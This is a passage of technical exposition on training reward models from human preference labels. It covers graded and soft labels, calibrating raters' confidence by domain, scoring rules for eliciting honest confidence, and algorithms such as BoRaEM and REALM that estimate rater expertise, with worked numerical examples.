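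They tested this by training small reward models on labels generated by a larger one. On a separate benchmark, a model based on Llama reached 76.7% accuracy with two-way labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. One based on Gemma reached 82.4% with two levels and about 85.8% with three or five. On new pairs from the original dataset, the number of levels hardly affected accuracy. The generated labels satisfied the assumption by design, so the experiment shows what graded labels can add if raters are right on average about how many people agree with them, which real raters may not be. Even if they are, the labels reflect what the population prefers, so when most people choose the more fluent tax answer, a perfectly calibrated soft label will favor it too.

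Afsharrad and colleagues later used grades from people and estimated from the data what each grade means. Their model extends the threshold for ties that Rao and Kupper introduced. It divides reward differences into ranges, one for each grade, and learns the boundaries along with the rewards. They trained three language models on each of two human datasets and tested all of them on two benchmarks. Their best version beat soft labels, margins and weights in 7 of the 12 combinations, but at least one of these older methods did better in the other five, so the gain isn't dependable.

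In another test, altering the training labels by one grade caused almost no loss of accuracy, because the learned boundaries adjusted. A habit that all raters share, such as saying "much better" too readily, may therefore do little harm. But the boundaries are the same for every rater and prompt, so they can't adjust to a rater who overstates only on tax prompts.

Khorasani and colleagues tried to separate the size of a difference from the difficulty of judging it. Their method, a version of direct preference optimization, subtracts a margin based on the stated grade and divides the result by a scale for each prompt:

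(d − m)/q

A large q means that judgments about a prompt are noisy, so 1/q plays the same role as the precision β. A single pair of answers provably can't determine q, and 22,112 of the 22,756 prompts in the HelpSteer3 data have only one pair. So q is estimated from features of the prompt, such as its domain, though the estimate may also reflect other kinds of error. An AI system trained with the learned scale beat one trained with a constant scale in 57.7% of comparisons judged by a reward model.

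Softening labels can help even without confidence ratings. Ma and colleagues trained their music reward model first on AI-generated labels and then on human ones. Replacing every AI label of 1 with 0.9 and shortening the first stage together raised final accuracy from 75.2% to 77.8% for musical quality and from 71.0% to 74.0% for following the prompt. Softening every label by the same amount corrects labels that are too certain on average, but it treats easy and hard pairs alike.

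### Calibration by domain

A developer who wants to use a rater's confidence as a probability can check it against questions with known answers. The developer mixes these questions into the rater's ordinary work, groups her answers by domain and stated confidence, and calculates the share she got right in each group. The developer then uses that share in place of her stated confidence.

Suppose a rater says she is 90% sure of her tax judgments but gets only 70% of them right. Using her stated 90% as a soft label implies a reward gap of ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. Replacing it with her actual accuracy of 70% reduces the gap to ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the penalty in the final training step has a strength of 1, training would then multiply the odds of her preferred answer by about 2.3 instead of 9.

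The correction has to be specific to the domain, as the same rater's results in cooking show. The bookkeeper is right far more often than she thinks, so her confidence ratings need to be raised instead.

| | States | Is right | Gap before correction | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater, tax | 90% | 70% | 2.20 | 0.85 |
| Same rater, cooking | 90% | 90% | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| Bookkeeper, tax | 55% | 90% | 0.20 | 2.20 |

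If the developer pooled the first rater's tax and cooking answers in equal numbers, she would appear right 80% of the time. The corrected gap would be 1.39 in both domains, which is too low for cooking and too high for tax. The developer also can't assume that people are well calibrated where they feel competent, since Heath and Tversky's students were more overconfident in their strong domain.

Calibrating every level of confidence separately takes many questions. A method that needs fewer assumes that a rater overstates her log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same factor at every level. For the tax rater, multiplying by about 0.39 turns 2.20 into 0.85. If she says 80%, her log-odds of 1.39 shrink to 0.53, which corresponds to 63%.

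Known answers can come from an expert or from pairs in which the developer already knows which output is better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), raters preferred the higher-quality output in 66.9% of such comparisons, so an average confidence of 80% would have been too high. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 raters each judged nine pairs, two of which were test questions. Those who got both test questions right were more accurate on the other seven pairs.

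Two test questions may be enough to spot a careless rater, but they aren't enough to calibrate a rater's confidence. If the tax rater gets 14 of 20 test questions right, a 95% confidence interval for her accuracy runs from about 50% to 90%, so the corrected gap could be anywhere from 0 to 2.20. If she gets 70 of 100 right, the range narrows to between 0.45 and 1.32. A developer could save money by pooling raters with similar backgrounds, but that might group the bookkeeper with people who overstate what they know. Test questions also tend to have clear answers, and a rater's confidence may be less accurate on the less clear questions that make up most of the work.

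A calibrated 70% describes one judgment, so developers need to be careful when they combine several. Suppose two raters independently prefer the same tax answer, each is right 70% of the time, and nothing else favors either answer. The chance that they are right is then 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84%, which implies a reward gap of 1.69. The soft-label loss would average their two labels and leave the gap at 0.85, because it treats 70% as the share of people who prefer the answer. To use the ratings as evidence about which answer is correct, the developer has to combine them into one label of 84% before training, which works only if the raters' errors are independent.

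### Paying for honest confidence

Raters have no particular reason to report their confidence carefully unless the report affects what they earn. Under a scoring rule, their pay depends on both the probability they state and whether their judgment is right. The quadratic rule, for instance, might pay $1 minus the square of the error, where the error is the distance between the stated probability and 1 if the judgment is right, or 0 if it is wrong. A rater who believes she has a 70% chance of being right expects to earn $0.79 if she says 70% (0.7 × $0.91 + 0.3 × $0.51), but only $0.75 if she says 90%.

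Honest reporting is the rater's best strategy only if she cares solely about her average earnings. To allow for dislike of risk, economists often use a version of the payment rule that pays in chances of winning a fixed prize. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (Pęski and Stewart, 2025) cites an experiment in which people reported their beliefs more accurately when they were told only that honesty would maximize their expected payment than when researchers explained how this version calculates it. A rater judging hundreds of pairs may be even less inclined to work through the formula.

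Paying for confidence ratings can also change the choice itself. Suppose the form allows ties, and the cook is certain that two contradictory tax answers are not equally good but has no idea which is right. If she picks one and says 50%, the quadratic rule pays her $0.75. If she picks "tie" and says there is a 0% chance that this is correct, it pays $1. She gives up a 50% chance of the bonus for a correct choice, but she still earns more on average if that bonus is less than $0.50. Pęski and Stewart show which questions a researcher can pay for without creating this incentive. When the reward for a correct answer is fixed, basing the confidence payment on bets can avoid the problem.

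Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, used bets of this kind with 118 students. The students estimated the share of white squares in a grid and could win $3 if they were within three percentage points. They then stated how high the chance of winning a $3 lottery would have to be for them to prefer it to betting on their estimate. The lottery's odds were drawn at random. If they were better than the odds a student had stated, she got the lottery. Otherwise she kept the bet. A student who is 70% sure of her estimate should say 70%. If she says 90% and draws an 80% lottery, she keeps a bet she thinks has only a 70% chance of winning. Most students seemed to understand the method. When the whole grid was black and the answer was obvious, 104 of them correctly reported complete confidence both times.

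This choice is a problem because it is almost the same one Heath and Tversky used to find competence effects. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the switching point equals a person's confidence only if she is indifferent between vague and known odds. People who dislike vague odds will report too little confidence, and people who seek them out will report too much.

In the earlier example, the cook weighted a 70% chance as 0.75 in cooking and 0.50 in tax. If she weights lottery odds accurately, her switching point will be 75% for a cooking judgment and 50% for a tax judgment, although she believes each has a 70% chance of being right. Used as soft labels, these switching points imply reward gaps of 1.10 and 0, whereas her belief implies 0.85 for both. A developer who relied on the bets would conclude that her tax judgments contain no information.

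Calibration by domain can remove much of this distortion. Suppose the cook's switching point for tax questions is 50%, but she gets about 70% of the tax test questions right. The developer can then replace the 50% with 70% without knowing why it was too low. This only works if she feels the same way about betting on tax test questions as on ordinary tax questions. The developer could instead ask her for a probability without a bet, which avoids the effect of felt competence on betting but gives her less reason to think about the number.

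Another problem is that standard methods, including the quadratic rule, fail to reveal what a rater believes if she has a personal stake in the answer, as *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains. Suppose a rater is a freelancer who works from home and will save thousands of dollars if the rent deduction is legal. A small prize might matter less to her if she also gets the deduction, so her bets would understate how likely she thinks the deduction is to be legal.

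### Questions without an answer key

Confidence ratings can be calibrated only if the raters' judgments can be checked against a fact. A tax adviser can say whether an answer states a rule correctly, but not whether a short answer or one with more warnings is better for a freelancer. If a rater says she is 90% sure that she prefers the answer with warnings, there may be no fact that makes her right or wrong, and so no accuracy rate to compare with her 90%.

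Her record on tax facts doesn't supply the missing figure, because overstating her knowledge of a rule doesn't mean she overstates how much she values caution. Applying the tax correction would cut the reward gap for the warnings from 2.20 to 0.85 and weaken a preference she may hold firmly. The opposite error is also possible, since a tax adviser who is perfectly calibrated on the rules might be vague about which tone she prefers.

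Developers can instead check other predictions, such as how likely a rater thinks she is to make the same choice next week, by repeating the comparison then, as the memory study did. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest giving raters less weight in training if they fail consistency checks like this one, though a consistent preference can still rest on a factual mistake.

They could also ask what share of people would agree with her, following the guideline that Liu, Pan and colleagues propose, and survey more people to find out. But on questions of value, a rater who strongly prefers the answer with warnings, and knows that only 25% of people do, would have to mark it "slightly worse". Her label might be an excellent prediction of what other people prefer, but it wouldn't show her own preference.

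Graded scales can also unintentionally give values less influence than facts. The instructions for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reserve "slightly better" for responses that are equally correct and differ only in minor ways or by personal preference. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, a strong personal preference then counts a third as much as a "much better" rating based on a factual error. That may be the right priority for tax advice, but it is a decision about whose preferences count and shouldn't depend on how a developer numbered the grades.

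It would be safer to ask raters about their beliefs and values separately, as in the test proposed earlier, and to calibrate only the beliefs. Ma and colleagues' data suggest the separation would be imperfect, since their raters were less confident about each question when their beliefs and values favored different clips.

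## Estimating rater expertise and choosing whom to ask

Checking raters against a tax adviser's answers is expensive, but developers often already have data on how much raters agree with one another. People who know a rule tend to pick the same answer, while people who guess agree only by chance. Researchers use this pattern to estimate each rater's expertise without an answer key, and some then use the estimates to decide whom to ask next.

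### Expertise from agreement

Suppose a tax adviser is right about 95% of tax pairs, the bookkeeper about 90% and the cook about 55%, and their mistakes are independent. The adviser and the bookkeeper agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10). The adviser and the cook agree 54.5% of the time, and the bookkeeper and the cook 54%.

A developer who sees only these three agreement rates can work out the accuracies. Call a rater's edge twice her accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For any two raters, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their edges. The three products here are 0.72, 0.09 and 0.08, so the square of the adviser's edge is

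0.72 × 0.09 / 0.08 = 0.81

Her edge is therefore 0.9 and her accuracy 95%. But −0.9 squared is also 0.81. If all three people picked the worse answer as reliably as they now pick the better one, they would agree just as often, so the developer has to assume that most raters are right more often than wrong.

The calculation also fails when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose the bookkeeper and the cook were replaced by two people who always pick the more fluent answer and are right 60% of the time. They would agree with each other on every pair, and the adviser would agree with each of them 59% of the time. The formula would then put their accuracy at 100% and the adviser's at 59%.

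Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method for estimating rater expertise in 1979. As Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026) explain in *REALM*, it estimates a table of error rates for each rater without knowing the right answers. It alternates between inferring the answers from the error rates and the error rates from the answers. Crowd-BT, published in 2013, applied the idea to comparisons. It gives each rater a probability of reporting the choice that the Bradley-Terry formula would produce; otherwise, the rater reports the opposite. A rater whose probability is one half is guessing. According to *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Crowd-BT needs some questions with known answers to set its starting values.

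### BoRaEM step by step

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* introduces an algorithm called BoRaEM, which gives each rater s a precision β_s and each item a reward:

P(w over l) = σ(β_s(r_w − r_l))

Here w is the item the rater chose and l is the one she rejected. The value of β is 1 for an ideal rater, 0 for one who guesses, and −1 for one who picks the worse item as reliably as an ideal rater picks the better one.

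BoRaEM and Crowd-BT model poor judgment differently. A Crowd-BT rater with a probability of 0.8 never picks the better answer more than 80% of the time, however large the gap in quality. A BoRaEM rater with a β of 0.5 picks it 62% of the time when the gap is 1 and 98% when it is 8. Crowd-BT seems closer to the cook's ignorance of tax, since a ruinous deduction looks no more suspicious to her than a harmless one. BoRaEM suits someone who misses small differences in quality but notices large ones.

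Fitting the model directly is hard because the unknown β and the unknown rewards are multiplied together. BoRaEM therefore updates them in turn:

1. It starts by giving every rater a β of 0.8.
2. For each comparison, it takes the current reward gap d = r_w − r_l and calculates κ = tanh(βd/2)/(2βd). This number is 0.25 when the model expects a coin toss and falls as the expected result becomes more certain.
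3. With the rewards held fixed, it sets each rater's β to ½Σd / Σκd², where the sums run over her comparisons.
4. With every β held fixed, it solves a set of linear equations for the rewards.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 several times, returns to step 2, and stops when the fit no longer improves. The κ values come from Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which replaces the logistic formula with a quadratic one that has an exact solution at each step.

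Suppose a rater has judged four pairs of answers. In one pair, the two answers' current rewards differ by 2, and in the other three they differ by 1. She picks the higher-scoring answer in every pair except one with a gap of 1, so her d values are 2, 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 3. With β at 0.8, κ is 0.207 for the gap of 2 and 0.237 for the others, so Σκd² is 1.54. Her new β is half the sum of her d values divided by Σκd², which is 1.5/1.54, or 0.97.

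If her one mistake had been on the pair with the gap of 2, the d values would have added up to only 1 and her new β would have been 0.32. She is right three times out of four in both cases, but a mistake on an easy pair lowers β much more.

Four comparisons are little evidence, so BoRaEM adds 1 to the denominator by default, which pulls β towards zero. The two results become 0.59 and 0.20. With forty comparisons in the same proportions they would be 0.91 and 0.30, because the added 1 has less effect as the number of comparisons grows.

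The new β values then change the rewards. Suppose a rater with a β of 0.8 prefers answer A and one with a β of 0.2 prefers B. Ordinary training would count both preferences equally and fit a reward gap of zero. The first pass through step 4 gives a gap of 1.76 in A's favor, and further rounds bring it to about 2.15 (leaving out a small correction that keeps rewards from growing too large).

Each round improves the fit, but the algorithm can settle on a solution that isn't the best. The paper's proof that each update comes close to the best available covers only rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, where even an ideal rater picks the better item at most 55% of the time. BoRaEM scales rewards to a typical size of 1, so the proof gives little assurance about ordinary use.

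### Doubling the rewards and halving the betas

The predicted choices depend only on β times the reward gap, so a β of 0.8 with a gap of 1 gives the same predictions as a β of 0.4 with a gap of 2. Doubling every reward and halving every β therefore leaves all predictions unchanged.

BoRaEM fixes the zero point and scale of the rewards by convention. After each round it shifts the rewards so that they average zero, then divides them by their root mean square, a measure of their typical size. To compensate, it multiplies every β by that root mean square. Suppose three answers have rewards of 3, 0 and 0, and a rater has a β of 0.4. Shifting gives 2, −1 and −1, with a root mean square of 1.41. Dividing gives 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and the rater's β rises to 0.57. The product of β and the reward gap between the first two answers stays at 1.2.

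An estimated β is relative. A developer can use it to conclude that one rater is twice as precise as another, but can't convert a β of 0.57 into an accuracy without knowing how far apart the answers are in quality.

### Results on real comparisons

*Finding the Signal in the Spam* tests BoRaEM on two public datasets where the correct order is known. In one, 4,091 people judged which of two faces was older, and in the other, 624 people judged which of two passages was harder to read. The figures show how often each method put two items in the correct order.

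| | Faces | Passages |
|---|---|---|
| Photos or passages | 9,150 | 472 |
| Comparisons | 250,249 | 11,763 |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

Estimating rater expertise barely helped with the faces. The dataset's collectors had already removed raters who failed test questions with large age gaps, so there may have been little unreliability left to find. It helped more with the passages, where Crowd-BT did slightly better than BoRaEM. But BoRaEM was much faster, taking 7 seconds on the faces compared with 138 for Crowd-BT.

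The advantage became clear when the researchers added artificial bad raters to the face data. Some chose at random, some always picked the same side of the screen, and some reversed the correct choice. With up to 44% bad raters in the pool, BoRaEM stayed among the most accurate methods, while plain Bradley-Terry became much less accurate. But in simulations with few comparisons and no raters who reversed their choices, plain Bradley-Terry did better, because BoRaEM had to estimate an extra number for every rater from very little data.

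Reward-model data differ from both datasets in how often each item is compared. Each face appears in about 55 comparisons, so BoRaEM can learn a reward for each one. Most prompts in HelpSteer3 have a single pair of answers, so a developer would have to replace these separate rewards with a model that scores any answer from its text, which the paper leaves to future work. Judging ages also takes no specialized knowledge, so the face results don't show how well the method would find the few people who know a tax rule.

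### Ignoring a rater

REALM, the method that Ghiasvand and colleagues propose, estimates expertise while it trains a language model. It learns from labels, such as the right option in a multiple-choice question, and hasn't been applied to comparisons. It assumes that a rater either gives the label the model would give or guesses:

P(label y) = β · P_model(y) + (1 − β)/K

K is the number of options, and β now runs from 0 to 1. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the rater's label a probability of 5%. Ordinary training would update the model towards that label at full strength. REALM multiplies the update by the probability that the label wasn't a guess, which is 0.045/(0.045 + 0.025), or 64%, for a rater with a β of 0.9 and 2% for one with a β of 0.1.

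Ghiasvand and colleagues tested this on labels from real crowdworkers. One dataset recorded whether workers considered Wikipedia comments personal attacks, and the researchers built a pool from its 150 most accurate and 150 least accurate workers. With one label per comment, a model trained with REALM was 92.4% accurate, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. With all the labels, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 91.6% for the Dawid-Skene method and 84.9% for majority voting. REALM also had the highest accuracy in every comparison on two other datasets with similarly mixed pools.

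Those pools were deliberately extreme. On a fourth dataset, labeled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM and ordinary training differed by at most 0.4 points. A developer who already recruits raters carefully should expect a difference closer to that.

REALM's estimates of expertise are less dependable than the models it trains. Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated raters with known accuracy and compared that accuracy with the β that REALM learned. They treated β as accuracy, but under the formula a rater who guesses is sometimes right, so accuracy is β + (1 − β)/K. The table therefore includes the β that the formula implies for each simulated accuracy.

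| Rater's true accuracy | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, implied β | 0.87 | 0.33 | below 0 |
| Four options, learned β (science questions) | 0.81–0.84 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| Two options, implied β | 0.80 | 0 | below 0 |
| Two options, learned β (everyday physics) | 0.28–0.44 | 0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |

With four options, the estimates on this dataset are close to what the formula implies, though they were further off on some others. With two options, a rater who is right half the time is guessing, so 0.01 is correct for her. But a rater who is right 90% of the time should get 0.80, and the estimates range from less than half that to slightly more than half. Ghiasvand and colleagues explain that knowledge and guessing are hardest to tell apart when there are only two options, which is a bad sign for reward modeling because its comparisons normally have two. REALM still ranked the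 raters in roughly the right order, which may be enough to decide whom to trust more.

The last column shows another limit of REALM. If a rater is right 10% of the time on two-option questions, reversing her answers would make them 90% accurate, but REALM can only ignore them.

### Reversing a rater's choices

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can use such a rater's choices. It trains simulated robots from comparisons of short clips of behavior and gives each rater a trust value that multiplies the reward gap, as β does in BoRaEM. A rater's trust value rises if her choices fit the current rewards, drifts towards zero if they are unrelated to the rewards, and becomes negative if they consistently contradict them. When the value is negative, the method treats her choice of one clip as evidence for the other.

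The method fixes the scale by dividing every rater's trust value by the largest absolute value, so that the value furthest from zero becomes 1 or −1. This leaves the signs undetermined, because flipping the sign of every reward and every trust value doesn't change the predictions. A robot trained on the reversed rewards would learn to do the opposite of what people want.

Hosseini and colleagues let the majority decide. They start with equal trust in every rater and a reward of zero for every clip, so the first update works like an ordinary vote. Once the rewards favor one direction, they raise their trust in raters who agree with that direction and lower it for those who disagree. The table shows how often the learned rewards pointed in the right direction in 200 runs with four simulated raters.

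| Raters | Rewards start at zero | Rewards start large and random |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 guessing | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

When the reversed raters were in the majority, the method treated their labels as correct and reversed the reliable rater's. With ten raters, it found the right direction about 99% of the time if reliable raters outnumbered reversed ones, but did little better than chance if the two groups were equal in size.

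The method succeeded about 85% of the time in a simulated task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole and one of the four raters was reversed, while a learner that trusted all raters equally almost never succeeded. A consistently reversed rater can be more useful than a guesser. When Hosseini and colleagues replaced one of three guessers in a pool of five raters with a reversed rater, a simulated walker's average score after 500 comparisons rose from 263 to 533.

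All these raters were simulated, and the reversed ones had the opposite preferences to the reliable ones. Real raters seldom differ so consistently; a saboteur might, but a person who lacks knowledge is usually right about some pairs and wrong about others. In a test where the bad rater reversed only some of her choices, the method gave her a trust value near zero or slightly positive, so her choices had little influence.

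### Expertise that varies by domain

A single β per rater can't describe the cook, whose β was 3 for cooking and 0.2 for tax. If her comparisons are split evenly between the two domains and the gap between responses is always 1, the best-fitting single β is 1.1, which implies that she is right 75% of the time in both. A developer using it would trust her too little on cooking and far too much on tax.

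Daniels-Koch and Freedman measured how much knowing each rater's domains might help. They used four simulated raters, each with a specialty. A rater's β was 1 for comparisons at the center of its specialty and fell with distance from that center. A standard algorithm then used the raters' comparisons to learn two tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk.

| How the algorithm chose raters and pairs | Pole balancing | Walking |
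|---|---|---|
| Random rater | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert rater | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert rater, similar clips | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert rater, mixed rule | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The figures are average scores over five runs, with standard deviations. Asking the most expert rater more than tripled the score for walking. The gain for pole balancing was 360 points, but scores varied almost as much between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain with only five runs.

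The last two rows concern pairs that nobody can judge well. If one clip lies in one rater's specialty and the other lies in another's, every rater has a low β for the pair. The same could happen if a caterer asks how to cut costs and one answer recommends a cheaper cut of beef while the other recommends a tax deduction. The cook can judge only the first answer, and the adviser only the second. Choosing pairs of similar clips avoids the problem, but the clips can be too alike for the algorithm to learn much from them, which may be why this method hurt results in pole balancing. The mixed rule also favored pairs for which the reward model's predictions were uncertain.

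These experiments gave the algorithm every rater's β in advance. Daniels-Koch and Freedman point out that this is impossible with real people, so their results show how much good estimates of β might help, but not how to get them.

One version of REALM learns a separate β for each rater and task, provided the developer labels each question with its task. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on three question-answering datasets with three simulated raters, each reliable on only one dataset. Their largest model was right 61.4% of the time, compared with 54.9% with ordinary training. Hosseini and colleagues also describe a method, from a 2025 workshop paper by Pavel Czempin and co-authors, that uses comparisons to learn how expertise varies with context. It relies on a set of trusted comparisons to choose among versions of the trained model.

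Estimating each rater's expertise separately by domain leaves little data for each estimate. The raters for HelpSteer3 each made between 19 and 31 judgments on average, so with ten equally common domains, each rater would have about two or three judgments per domain. A developer could instead estimate how precise tax professionals are as a group on tax questions, but that would assign the bookkeeper the same precision as everyone who shares her job title.

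The scale problem also arises separately in each domain. If a developer doubles all the tax rewards and halves every rater's β for tax, the predictions stay the same, and the cooking comparisons can't rule this out. The developer can learn from the data that the adviser is ten times as precise as the cook on tax, but not that the cook is less precise on tax than on cooking, unless something links the two domains. The developer might assume that tax answers differ in quality about as much as recipes do, or use a reward model that gives accuracy the same weight in both domains. Either assumption could be wrong, which would make the estimates wrong too.

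### The most precise rater isn't always the most informative

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a learner often learns more from a less precise rater, so a developer who knows everyone's β should not always ask the rater with the highest one. Suppose the learner already knows that answer A is better than B but not whether the gap is 1 or 3. The table shows how often raters with different precision would pick A.

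| Rater's β | Gap of 1 | Gap of 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% | 20 points |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 22 points |
| 3 | 95% | almost 100% | 5 points |
| Very high | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A perfect rater picks A whether the gap is small or large, so the learner can't infer the gap's size from her choice. A rater with a β of 1 makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so how often she errs helps the learner estimate it.

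Barnett and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates the probability of each possible reward function. Before each comparison, it calculates how accurate its estimates would be, on average, after each rater's answer, and asks the rater whose answer is expected to improve them most. They tested it on a simulated restaurant recommender with 21 raters whose precision (β) ranged from 0 to 4. It learned the rewards more accurately than a rule that always asked the most precise rater. The algorithm tended to choose more precise raters at first, when it was still learning which restaurants were better, and less precise raters later, when it was learning how much better they were.

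This depends on mistakes becoming rarer as the gap grows. If the cook picks whichever tax answer is more fluent, her mistakes depend on fluency, not on how much better the correct answer is. An algorithm that treated her as a rater with a low β would still infer the gap from them. The approach also assumes that every rater wants the same thing, that each rater's β is the same for every question, and that the learner knows it. According to Hosseini and colleagues, *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (Freedman et al., 2026) lets the learner infer the raters' characteristics as well.

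### Choosing the question and the rater together

A precise rater is wasted on a pair where the better answer is already clear, so it makes sense to choose the rater and the pair together. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) do this in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using a separate β for each rater in each category of question, such as economics or music. Their reward model represents each answer as a fixed list of numbers taken from a language model and learns a weight for each number.

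They use a criterion from statistics called D-optimal design. It favors the comparisons that most reduce the volume of the region in which the true weights could plausibly lie. For a given pair, the information from one comparison is proportional to

β² p(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the rater picks the better answer. The β² rewards precision, and p(1 − p) falls to zero as the choice becomes predictable. If the gap is 1, the cook's β of 3 for a recipe pair gives 0.41 and her β of 0.2 for a tax pair gives 0.01, so asking her about the recipe yields about 41 times as much information. But if the gap is 4, her recipe choice is so predictable that the tax comparison would be more informative. By this formula, the best rater for any pair is one who would pick the better answer about 92% of the time.

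The calculation estimates the gap from the comparisons collected so far. Liu and colleagues criticize earlier designs for skipping this estimate and using an approximation that ignores how predictable the choice is. They prove that, with enough data, their method leaves a region of uncertainty at least as small as any other way of choosing pairs and raters would. They also prove an upper limit on the loss from using the learned rewards. Ignoring minor factors, this limit is proportional to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, so collecting four times as many roughly halves it. In simulations and on language-model data, their method learned better rewards than the alternatives they tried.

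The proofs treat every β as known. For real raters, Liu and colleagues suggest estimating it from past comparisons, and they did so for PRISM, the dataset in which people score an AI system's replies. Early errors in these estimates could become permanent. If the bookkeeper gets her first three tax comparisons wrong by bad luck, the algorithm may give her a low β, stop sending her tax questions, and so never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. Sending a small share of questions to randomly chosen raters would guard against this.

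### What a reliability estimate leaves out

All of these methods estimate reliability from choices and never measure how competent a rater feels, which can be an advantage. If raters picked their own questions, the podcast listener would probably volunteer for tax and the bookkeeper wouldn't, but an algorithm could learn from the bookkeeper's choices that she is good at tax questions. However, a high β for tax doesn't show whether she skips pairs or favours hedged answers because she doubts herself.

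Felt competence can also distort estimates of rater expertise. In the earlier example of 100 raters, the 30 who felt competent in tax mostly picked the specific answer and the other 70 mostly picked the hedged one, so ordinary training fitted a gap of −0.27 instead of the true +1. If a developer applied the method of Hosseini and colleagues to pairs like this one, the 30 would get negative trust because they disagree with the majority. The method would then reverse their choices and fit a gap of −1.5. A method that can only ignore raters would drop the same 30 and fit −1.

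Everyone in that example had the same values, but when values differ, the methods can exclude a minority's preferences even though the minority has made no mistake. In the example of the drug's side effects, 70% of the clinicians but only 20% of the more numerous patients preferred the terse answer. Ordinary training on everyone's answers fitted a gap of −0.41. With signed trust, the patients' answers determine the direction of the gap and the clinicians' trust turns negative. The gap becomes −1.39, the same as the developer would get without the clinicians' answers.

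In practice a rater judges many kinds of pairs, and clinicians and patients would agree on most of them. The estimated trust in clinicians would then stay positive but fall somewhat, and their opinions would count for less on every question, including those about drugs, where they know more. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* calls a rater with a negative β "adversarial", which fits only if there is one correct reward and she is working against it. Barnett and colleagues leave raters with different reward functions to future work. NUTMEG lets each group have its own correct labels, but the developer has to define the groups beforehand.

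A developer could check whether raters with low trust agree with one another. Two people who guess agree half the time, while two of the clinicians agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and that difference would be easy to detect over many pairs. Agreement within the group would rule out guessing, but it wouldn't show whether these raters have different values from other raters or are making the same mistake, because people who rely on fluency also agree with one another.

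Questions with known answers, like those used to calibrate confidence, would help with that. If the low-trust raters do well on factual questions about drugs, ignorance probably doesn't explain their preference, and the developer shouldn't reduce their weight. If they do badly, the developer could use the estimate of their expertise in a method that requires one, such as reliability-aware preference learning. The estimate should apply only to factual questions, since a patient who gets the pharmacology wrong can still know how much detail she wants to read.
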